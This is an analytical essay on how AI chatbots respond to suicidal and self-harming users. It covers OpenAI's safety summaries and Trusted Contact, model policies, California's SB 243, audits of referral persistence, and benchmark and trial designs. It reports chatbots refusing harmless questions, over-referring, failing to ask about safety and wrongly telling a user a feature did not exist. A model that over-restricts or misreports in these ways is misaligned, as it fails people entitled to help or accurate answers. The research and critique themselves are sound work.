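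OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) includes an example of a user who says he might kill himself. Under the spec, ChatGPT should respond warmly, acknowledge his feelings without judging him, and "never change or quit the conversation". The recommended reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to a friend, relative or counsellor, and gives two crisis lines. It doesn't ask whether he has a plan or how soon he might act, which a 988 counsellor would try to find out early on.

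If he asks for information that would help him hurt himself, ChatGPT should withhold it, keep talking and show crisis lines for his country (steps 5 and 6). He then closes the app.

Four days later, he opens a new chat and asks what his sister would need to take over his dog and his bank account. People ask this for ordinary reasons, such as a long trip, but since May 2026 ChatGPT may have a safety summary, a short factual note about earlier signs of danger. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety work writes these notes. The company keeps them for a limited time, separately from the memory that personalises answers, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With such a note, ChatGPT could ask how he has been since their last conversation before discussing the bank account.

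ChatGPT also overlooked earlier warning signs in Sam Nelson's case, but a user like Nelson, who wanted to get high and not to die, might never trigger a safety summary. The summaries focus on self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not drugs.

The man then writes that he is going to end his life tonight. His sister may now hear about it through Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults that OpenAI describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

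1. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. When monitoring software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages him to get in touch himself and suggests how to begin.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims for this to take less than an hour.
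4. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and links to advice on sensitive conversations, but includes no chat details or transcripts.

This is step 7 of the ladder, and OpenAI has designed it with some care. The notice gives the man a chance to call his sister first, which would achieve the same thing less intrusively. Reviewers can stop many false alarms, and the sister learns little about what he wrote.

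But a suicidal crisis can develop within minutes, so an hour is a long time. OpenAI also doesn't describe any step after the message. If the sister is asleep, ChatGPT can only keep urging the man to call someone.

### Finding the contact feature

Trusted Contact protects only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that four months after the launch, the reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. The app also didn't mention the feature when a colleague created a new account. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about it by voice, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app and corrected itself only when she insisted.

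OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that all users should ideally be invited to choose a contact before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the feature simple to set up, but thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues ran, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for much the same thing, a contact they could choose in advance while thinking clearly.

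Those people already belonged to support groups. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade someone who has never told anyone. Suicidal people often believe they are a burden, so naming a contact can feel like imposing on that person. A therapist would help them choose someone. Offering the feature to everyone at sign-up would partly solve this, because people who are well have less reason to feel they are asking too much. It still wouldn't help people who have nobody to name.

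### Alerts about teenagers

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents before alerts for adult users. Adam Raine's parents sued the company in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died. In September, OpenAI launched parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can receive an alert when there are signs of acute distress.

Adults choose the contact they trust most, but a teenager's alert goes to a parent or guardian, who is sometimes part of the danger. Letting teenagers name a different adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would reduce that risk.

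OpenAI also asks its models to take extra care in conversations with users under 18 about self-harm, dangerous activities and substances, disordered eating, or keeping unsafe behaviour secret. This list goes beyond suicide and covers the 15-year-old climber and a teenager who wants to fast. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further change in August that clarified how models should handle relational interactions with teenagers.

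Principles like these are weak evidence of what teenagers experience. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has reported large improvements in how ChatGPT handles suicide and self-harm. The October 2025 figures in the table come from the company's account of its work with clinicians, and the May 2026 figures come from its announcement of safety summaries.

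| Reported result | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer replies that fell short (October 2025) | Later safeguards and model against August's GPT-5, in real use | Estimated compliance with OpenAI's own guidelines |
| 52% fewer undesired replies (October 2025) | New GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations |
| 91% of replies compliant, up from 77% (October 2025) | New GPT-5 against the previous one | Automatic grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations |
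| Safe responses up 50% (May 2026) | After the context updates against before | Long simulated conversations |
| Safe responses up 39% (May 2026) | The same, on GPT-5.5 Instant | Simulated risk spread over several conversations |

These results, from three kinds of measurement, are decent evidence that ChatGPT's replies moved in the direction OpenAI wanted. OpenAI chose hard test cases, so the error rates in its tests don't represent ordinary use. The May figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. A 50 per cent improvement could mean going from 20 to 30 safe replies in a hundred, or from 60 to 90.

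A safe reply is also hard to define precisely. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Platformer writes that there is little agreement on what a developer should do when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, and that users can easily ignore a hotline message.

None of the figures measure whether a user called anyone or was safer the next day. They also give little evidence about over-restriction. OpenAI tested whether safety summaries made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. But over-restriction is most likely when users have thought carefully about a risky choice, so a better test would include mountaineers and people planning religious fasts.

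The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention, because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a capable adult as fragile in a later conversation. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the summaries about them.

### Choice in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is organised around five values, including minimising harm and human agency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and give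 him a chance to reflect, but it may not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

This is close to soft paternalism. ChatGPT could question the woman who wants to fast, but it couldn't obstruct her just because it predicts she will regret fasting. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The document illustrates reflection with an angry email that the user might regret, which is much easier to handle than a possible eating disorder.

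The Model Spec also distinguishes hard rules, which no user can change, from defaults, which users can. In the October 2025 version, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a hard rule, but the guidance on supportive conversations about mental health is a default. A user could therefore tell ChatGPT to stop suggesting professional help. This is a reasonable request from a grieving person who has already heard the suggestion five times, but following it would be dangerous if the user planned to attempt suicide that night.

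OpenAI's example about eating disorders shows how hard the middle steps are to write. A user who hates her body asks how to starve herself without others noticing. The recommended reply is sympathetic, says that starvation isn't healthy or sustainable, and offers "alternative ways to get to what you want". It correctly withholds the advice she asked for. But what she wants may be a symptom of an eating disorder, and the reply neither asks about it nor suggests seeing a doctor.

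*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on judgment. It says the company's Claude models should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Askell and Carlsmith presumably had requests like the mountaineer's in mind.

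Under the constitution, businesses that build on Claude cannot stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users can ask it to stop suggesting professional help, but only if they show no signs of risk. This condition is better than an unconditional default because it lets a grieving user turn off the suggestions but keeps them on for a user who plans self-harm.

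Askell and Carlsmith warn against a rule that Claude always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. They worry that a model trained on such a rule could come to care more about covering itself than about the person it's talking to. They also accept that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT did what OpenAI intended by comparing its reply with a published example, which is harder to do with Claude.

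### Claude, Gemini and Grok

Saltz and Leibowicz provide the most useful comparison of the companies in their primer for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. They used public documents available in February 2026, so the table is a baseline from before Trusted Contact.

| Company | Response to suicide and self-harm | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Software that detects risk triggers a crisis banner | Adults only |
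| Google (Gemini) | Flagged requests lead to crisis resources, and the conversation doesn't continue | Parental controls at 13 and under |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Sympathetic replies, calming exercises and crisis lines | Teen protections |
| xAI (Grok) | Crisis resources, reportedly shown inconsistently | Minimum age of 13, and a children's mode |

Claude's crisis banner is separate from the model's reply, which is a good design because users can see a telephone number without losing the conversation. Google's earlier approach withheld everything the user had asked for and offered only a referral. In April 2026, Google announced a crisis panel for Gemini that is closer to Claude's design. It connects users to a hotline with one tap and stays available for the rest of the conversation.

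Grok's policy bans the model from promoting harm to human life, including the user's own. But the ban doesn't cover how the model should talk with someone already thinking about suicide, and inconsistent referrals suggest that the model needs more guidance.

Saltz and Leibowicz collected chatbot replies to the same kind of suicidal message, and the replies varied in how much support they offered. One chatbot expressed concern, listed several crisis services and suggested contacting a friend, doctor or spiritual leader. Another refused in one sentence and gave the web address of a suicide prevention organisation. Both replies included a referral, so both would have passed a checklist that covered only referrals.

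Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a later analysis, sorts companies' responses into six common types. It also notes that some users would rather talk to the AI than be handed over to a human, a problem that better wording may not solve.

None of these companies appears to send emergency services to adults who may harm themselves. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that referred such cases to the police or connected users directly to human help. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report an imminent threat to other people, but that it didn't report self-harm because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Trusted Contact didn't change this, since it alerts a friend or relative.

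In September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal user under 18 was in imminent danger and the company couldn't reach the parents. For adults, crisis lines carry out active rescue (step 8), but chatbots still don't. This choice is defensible because police could be sent to a false alarm, but OpenAI should tell users about it, since someone who has typed out a suicide plan may assume that help is on its way.

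### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 was one of the first laws to regulate how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it, the law may well cover ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions, though courts will have to decide how broadly it applies.

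A company that operates a companion chatbot in California has several duties.

- It must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content, and must publish details of it.
- The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled.
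- When it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for a court order and damages of 1,000 dollars per violation, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees.

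New York had already passed a similar law, which took effect in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. The ban could discourage some of the middle steps, such as helping a suicidal user write a safety plan. This is good practice at a crisis line, but a cautious lawyer might worry that it looks like therapy. Partnership on AI lists conflicting legal requirements and requirements unsupported by evidence among the main difficulties for companies.

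### A referral and then what?

SB 243 requires one part of step 6 of the intervention ladder. A company can meet the referral duty with a banner that appears whenever its software detects suicidal language. The law allows the protocol to include more, but doesn't require the chatbot to ask whether the user has a plan, help him decide whom to call, or find out what is stopping him. It also leaves out most self-harming choices. It would not have helped Sam Nelson with his questions about drugs, and it would help the woman planning a fast only if a court counted her fast as self-harm.

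SB 243 also does not specify what a chatbot should do when the user declines the referral, as many will. The next section covers an audit of what chatbots do at that moment. Companies must report annually how many referrals they issue, not how many people accept them, so a chatbot that showed the same phone number ten times to a man who had already refused to call would add ten to the total.

The incentives also favor too many referrals over too few. A user who never saw a crisis line may have grounds to sue, but one who got a needless referral and stopped talking probably doesn't. The requirement to prevent suicidal content is vague enough that a cautious company could shut down any conversation about suicide, which the Model Spec tells ChatGPT not to do.

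California lawmakers have considered a stronger measure. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses a bill to create "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. The committee was responding to evidence that chatbots can trap vulnerable users in a loop that reinforces harmful beliefs, which a pause could break. However, a pause would do harm if it cut off a suicidal user in crisis who had nobody else to talk to, so it would need to connect the user with a person.

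Draft Chinese rules from December 2025 would have required a human to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide, and the company to notify a guardian or emergency contact. These steps are higher on the ladder than providing a phone number and do more to get the person help, but the trigger is very broad for one of the most intrusive steps.

Writing a complete ladder into law would be premature because nobody knows which middle steps work best. *Supplementary Report* (2026), prepared for Virginia's legislators, describes a choice between the risks of doing nothing about the harms and the risks of untested policies, and notes a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting. Requiring companies to report what happened after each referral, as far as they can tell, would modestly improve SB 243. They could count how many users opened the link, declined or left the conversation,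 without identifying anyone.

### Monitoring and consent in advance

All of these measures depend on software that looks for signs of danger in private conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots generally lack protections equivalent to American health privacy law, and that users often don't know how a company will keep or use what they disclose. If users come to think a chatbot may report them to the authorities, some will hide suicidal thoughts from it, as some people already do with therapists.

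Alerts do more harm than good if they stop too many suicidal users from talking openly with a chatbot. Let *b* be the benefit that a suicidal user gets from talking openly, *a* the average extra benefit from the possibility of an alert, and *q* the share of users who stop talking openly because of it. If those users get no benefit at all, alerts do more good than harm when *(1 − q)(a + b) > b*, which means *q < a/(a + b)*. If alerts add half as much benefit as the conversation itself, they are worth having as long as fewer than a third of users stop talking openly.

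Nobody has measured these quantities for a chatbot, but the inequality shows why it matters that Trusted Contact is optional. A user who would be afraid to talk can choose not to enrol, so *q* should be close to zero as long as she believes no one will be alerted without her agreement. Compulsory alerts, like those in the Chinese draft, would deter many more people from talking.

A user's agreement to alerts doesn't settle the objection to monitoring, because OpenAI checks for signs of suicide risk whether or not she has named a contact. It also didn't describe its safety summaries as optional when it announced them. There is a good case for some monitoring, since software can't show a crisis line to someone whose distress it hasn't detected. OpenAI can deter users less from confiding in ChatGPT by explaining plainly what the software looks for, when a human may read the conversation and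 how long any notes are kept, because "a limited time" is too vague for someone deciding what to disclose.

Trusted Contact resembles a psychiatric advance directive, but OpenAI lets users withdraw consent at any time by removing their contact. The man in the example could remove his sister just after ChatGPT warns him that it may notify her, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that would stop a review already under way.

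Letting him cancel respects what he wants now, but it defeats his reason for signing up, which was for someone to know if he ever reached this point. OpenAI could let users choose, while they are well, to delay the removal of a contact by a day. A contact who has become threatening would then stay on the account for that day, so the company shouldn't impose the delay on anyone who hasn't asked for it.

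## Measuring whether a chatbot took the right step

OpenAI mostly measures ChatGPT's replies against its own guidelines. Outside researchers usually base their standard on clinicians' ratings of either how risky a message is or how good the chatbot's reply was. Two audits of how chatbots respond to suicidal users show how much the result depends on what the researchers count.

### Thirty questions about suicide

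Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published the first audit in August 2025. They used 30 questions about suicide, which asked for statistics, advice about suicidal thoughts or information about methods. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated how much harm a direct answer to each question could do, on five levels from very low to very high. According to 404 Media, the team put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times in October 2024 and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered it directly.

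HealthDay (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and that neither they nor Gemini ever directly answered a very-high-risk one. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish the levels in between, since the odds of a direct answer to a low, medium or high-risk question were not statistically different from the odds for a very-low-risk one. Gemini was far less likely than the others to answer directly, with odds less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

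The chatbots behaved as if the ladder had only two steps. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* (2026) found the same weakness at middle levels of risk across four studies. In one, on veterans, chatbots underrated the most urgent cases and overrated the least urgent, and GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran.

McBain's design has two limits. Asking a question 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot answers that question, but the clinicians rated only five questions as high risk, so the audit provides much less evidence about high-risk questions in general. A direct answer also isn't always the riskier response. The medium level includes questions about means of suicide, but also requests for advice from people with suicidal thoughts, which any good counsellor would answer.

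### The same questions, newer models

All three models in that audit are now old, so its results are a baseline. Members of the same team repeated the test in March 2026 and reported the results in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They put the 30 questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, both in the consumer apps and through the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products on a model. The table pools the results for all five.

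| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers in the apps | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 100% |
| Low | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 71% | 87% |
| High | 48% | 80% |
| Very high | 5% | 25% |

Direct answers now become rarer as the risk rises, which they didn't in 2024. But the decline looks gradual partly because it averages questions that a chatbot answers directly almost always or almost never. In its app, Claude answered three of the five high-risk questions directly every time, a fourth in 3 per cent of attempts and the fifth never. Grok's app never gave a direct answer to two questions seeking advice about suicidal thoughts, in 200 attempts, although Grok always answered the same questions directly through the API. Counting direct answers makes the app look cautious here, even though it fails the people who most need a useful reply.

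The gap between the apps and the API suggests that much of the caution comes from the product around the model. A person who confides in a video game character may be talking to the same model without the app's protections.

Newer versions of a chatbot don't improve steadily. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5 on the same questions. The first directly answered 34 per cent of high-risk questions and 62 per cent of medium-risk ones, so it was rightly more cautious when the risk was higher. GPT-5.1 directly answered 79 per cent of the high-risk questions and 69 per cent of the medium-risk ones.

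The same study compared these models with Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, where most of the study's authors work. Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, but it also gave direct answers to very-low-risk questions, which ask about suicide statistics and policy, only 5 per cent of the time. The study treats Ash's low rate of direct answers as a strength. A therapy product might have reasons to avoid such topics, but by the restrictiveness test this is over-restriction, because a direct answer would have done almost no harm.

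Stamatis and colleagues also checked 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Clinicians found 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the product's separate detection software had missed. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Evidence from real users is rare and valuable, but this audit looked for missing crisis messages, not needless ones.

### When the user declines help

Many people turn down a referral the first time. Subigya Nepal and colleagues studied this situation in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation began with a simulated user disclosing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. The user declined each recommendation of a person or service outside the conversation, up to ten times. Once the chatbot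 stopped recommending help, or after the tenth refusal, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

All 17 chatbots passed the part of the test that laws like SB 243 cover. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7 per cent it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in persistence, which Nepal's team measured as the number of user refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. It averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending help after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

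| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusals sustained | 9.94 | 8.17 | 0.01 |
| Replies to refusals that urged outside help | 99.9% | 94.5% | 2.6% |
| Replies to refusals that asked about the user's safety | 2.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | 99.3% | 89.3% | 76.0% |

Gemini hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude asked in every reply and usually came back to the referral later. Measuring only persistence would still make Gemini look attentive and Claude negligent. GPT-5.6 Luna both persisted and asked about safety.

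The seriousness of the user's disclosure affected chatbots' persistence less than one would hope, and far less than the choice of chatbot did. Chatbots sustained an average of 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intention to act. After allowing for differences between chatbots, the gap was 1.26 refusals. Severity had a clearer effect on whether chatbots later returned to the referral, which they did in 40 per cent of the passive cases and 68 per cent of those with intent.

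In all five cases where the team could compare consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines and slightly in the Gemini line. It was already close to zero in the two Claude lines. The data can't show why persistence fell. OpenAI may have wanted fewer repetitive crisis messages, or the change may be a side effect of something else.

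### Should a chatbot drop the referral or repeat it?

Repeating a referral and dropping it both have possible benefits. A suicidal person can change his mind within minutes, so a second or third mention may persuade him when the first did not. But repeating advice he has just rejected can provoke reactance, and by the eighth time he learns nothing new from it. Dropping the referral may keep him talking. However, the chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80), and someone who comes to rely on a chatbot may have even less reason to call anyone.

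Nobody has measured which approach leads more people to get help, so neither a high nor a low persistence score is evidence of safety. Gatekeeper training teaches a third option that may be better than both, which is to ask what is stopping the person from getting help. Someone who won't call because he fears the police needs a different suggestion from someone who can't face talking aloud. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0 per cent) asked about such barriers.

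The number of repetitions is also the wrong measure when a user says he will act today. If he refuses every referral, a system with a higher step should consider taking it. The audit used plain models without a feature like Trusted Contact, so they had no higher step to take.

The scripted users limit what the audit can show. They had no age, history or reasons, and they declined in the same words and the same order each time. A chatbot that asked about barriers got the next scripted refusal instead of an answer, so the audit couldn't test whether asking works. Some of the refusals said that the user would rather keep talking to the chatbot, or had no one else to talk to, which invites a reply like "I'm here for you". Nepal and colleagues also accessed the models through an API, and Cantor's results suggest that the apps might behave differently. One language model labelled whether each reply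 contained a referral, and another coded the rest of its content. The second model's codes matched a human rater's on 91 per cent of judgments, in a sample of only 100 replies.

### Benchmarks that hardly penalise overreaction

Simulated users can be more flexible than a script. In VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health, a language model plays a user with a given level of risk and willingness to disclose it. Another model then judges the chatbot's replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an early version by having clinicians rate 90 conversations. The clinicians assessed whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI.

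The weakest point was asking. In 53 per cent of the clinicians' ratings on that item, the chatbot had done potentially serious harm by never checking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. (The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.)

VERA-MH penalizes false alarms only lightly. If a chatbot treats a user who is not at risk as suicidal, VERA-MH rates this "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and marks the other four items as not relevant. A chatbot could therefore offer a crisis line to every user who has had a bad week, with little effect on its score.

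Other tests have similar gaps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* rates whether each reply matches the seriousness of the risk, underreacts to it or misses it, but has no rating for a reply that overreacts. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), the broadest benchmark so far, tested 125 set-ups of 33 models on 200 cases each, including 40 with no active risk. But its two headline scores don't separate out those 40 cases. The set-ups averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, so that score barely distinguishes them. Their scores for how well they explored the risk varied much more, from 22 to 93.

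This tilt is understandable, since a missed crisis can end in death, but designers can build it into products without testing it. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a guardrail that treats any uncertain sign of crisis as a real one, and any question about medication quantities as a sign of crisis. A parent checking how much painkiller to give a child could set it off. The paper states that it has no evidence on whether the rule on uncertainty catches crises that other rules would miss.

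### Measures for an ordered ladder

A fairer test would ask clinicians which step they would take in each case and compare the chatbot's step with theirs. Number the steps of the chatbot ladder from 1 to 8. For each case *i*, let *cᵢ* be the clinicians' step, *mᵢ* the model's, and *dᵢ = mᵢ − cᵢ* the difference. Over *n* cases:

- Over-restriction is the average number of steps too high, *O = (1/n) Σ max(dᵢ, 0)*.
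- Under-intervention is the average number of steps too low, *U = (1/n) Σ max(−dᵢ, 0)*.
- Distance is the average gap in either direction, which equals *O + U*.

Two further measures need conversations in which a fact changes. They are how often the model moves up the ladder when a new fact leads the clinicians to move up, and how often it moves back down when they do. The invented example below uses the ladder's step numbers.

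| Moment in the conversation | Clinicians | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced climber asks about a solo winter route | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A woman asks for help with a very long religious fast | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| She adds that she has become afraid of eating | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| A man has suicidal thoughts but no plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| He says he has a plan for tonight | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| A friend arrives and takes the means away | 6 | 7 | 6 |

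Each model matches the clinicians in three of six cases. In the other three cases, Model A is too high by two steps, one step and one step, so its over-restriction is 4/6, or 0.67. Model B is too low by four steps in total.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Over-restriction | 0.67 | 0 |
| Under-intervention | 0 | 0.67 |
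| Moved up when the clinicians did | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Came down when the clinicians did | 0 of 1 | Never went up |

These models score the same on accuracy and distance, but most people would prefer one over the other. Model A interferes with the climber and stays on alert after the danger has passed. Model B misses a likely eating disorder and doesn't react to a plan for tonight.

One could combine the errors into a single score, *O + kU*, where *k* is how much worse it is to do too little than too much. Model A scores better for any *k* above 1. But *k* should be large for suicidal intent and much smaller for a considered risk like the climb, so with a single value, Model A's good record in emergencies would hide its paternalism. It is better to report *O* and *U* separately for considered choices, choices that may come from illness or distress, and suicidal intent.

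Real systems can also be equally accurate but make different errors. When Krishnan and colleagues tested how well systems grade suicidal posts, OpenAI's moderation tool and the open model Llama 3.3 both chose the psychiatrist's level 49.4 per cent of the time. The moderation tool was off by 0.68 levels on average and Llama by 0.59, because more of Llama's errors were small. However, average distance doesn't show whether a system's ratings were too high or too low. Neither does weighted kappa, another common statistic for ordered ratings, which penalises large errors more heavily than small ones.

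The ladder measures have a weakness too, because they treat every step as the same size. Going from step 7 to calling the emergency services is a much bigger move than going from step 1 to adding a warning. Withholding content and intervening in someone's life are also separate scales, so a careful evaluator would calculate the measures once for each.

The test cases should also include changes that ought to make no difference. If the climber mentions that he is autistic, the model should stay on the same step.

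### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians often disagree about which step is best, although all of the above assumes they agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using shared instructions. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.40 is usually considered poor. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, so adding more raters would not remove the disagreement.

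Other studies report better agreement, partly because they ask narrower questions. K-Bench's clinicians gave the same answer 98 per cent of the time on items about clinical judgement, but only 66 per cent of the time when grading the severity of a suicide risk. VERA-MH's clinicians agreed fairly well, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance. Even so, in more than a quarter of their disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

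In the results reported for both benchmarks, a language-model judge matched the clinicians' consensus more closely than the clinicians matched one another. This doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks, so almost any competent rater will agree with it more than with a single colleague.

Evaluators should first find out what the clinicians disagree about. If one thinks the user has a plan and another doesn't, a clearer case description will help. If they agree on the facts but one would tolerate more risk to protect the user's freedom, they disagree about values, and more training in the rubric would only teach them to hide the disagreement. Clinicians have no special authority on how much risk to tolerate, so people who have lived with suicidal thoughts, drug users and mountaineers should also have a say.

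Averaging clinicians' answers is a poor solution because it can produce a step that none of them chose. If half would keep talking (step 4) and half would call for help (step 8), the average is step 6. An evaluator can instead record the lowest and highest steps that a reasonable share of clinicians would accept, and count an error only when the model's step is outside that range. If most would accept step 4 or 5 for the woman's fast, a model that chooses either step is right, and one that chooses step 7 is two steps too high. When the range is very wide, the case reveals little about the model, and the evaluator should publish it as an open question instead of scoring it.

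### What a transcript can't show

Even perfect agreement among clinicians would show only that a reply looks right to experts. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that transcripts are not enough, because two people can write much the same words in different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some who sound alarming are in no danger. Harm can also build up over weeks through lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when no one would flag any single reply.

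Morrin wants evaluators to study whole conversations and measure what happens to the person afterwards. Right after a chat, evaluators could ask how agitated the person feels, how strongly they want to keep talking to the chatbot, and whether they would consider evidence against their beliefs. Later, evaluators could ask how the person slept and whether they contacted anyone. With consent, researchers could also link donated transcripts to health records. The records would show whether someone was later treated for self-harm, but would miss anyone who never sought treatment.

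Evaluations should measure behaviour as well as opinions. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that marked problems in replies, such as flattery or overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all of them said they were more aware of possible harms, but this awareness didn't necessarily lead to detectable changes in how they used chatbots. The study wasn't about self-harm, but a warning on step 2 of the ladder works in a similar way, and users who call it helpful may still do what they had planned.

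### Trials that randomise the steps

To find out whether one step works better than another, researchers have to compare similar people who received different steps. Two designs from health research suit intervention ladders well.

In a micro-randomised trial, software makes a new random choice each time a decision comes up. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues (2019) used this design in HeartSteps, a walking app. Several times a day for six weeks, the app randomly sent either a suggestion to be active or nothing, and the researchers counted steps over the next half hour. The suggestions worked well at first, but their effect wore off, which the researchers could easily have missed with a simple before-and-after comparison. A chatbot could likewise choose at random, whenever a user declines a referral, between repeating it and asking what stands in the way. Researchers would then see whether the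 user opened a crisis line's chat or messaged a friend within the next hour.

This design is best for small steps with quick effects. If one reply changes how the user responds for the rest of the week, its effects become hard to separate from those of later replies. The design is poorly suited to alerts because no one can undo a message to a user's sister before the next random choice.

A sequential trial randomises people again if the first step hasn't worked. William Pelham and colleagues (2016) started children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder on behavioural treatment or a low dose of medicine. They randomly assigned those who still had problems to more of the same treatment or to both treatments together. The children who began with behavioural treatment broke fewer classroom rules by the end.

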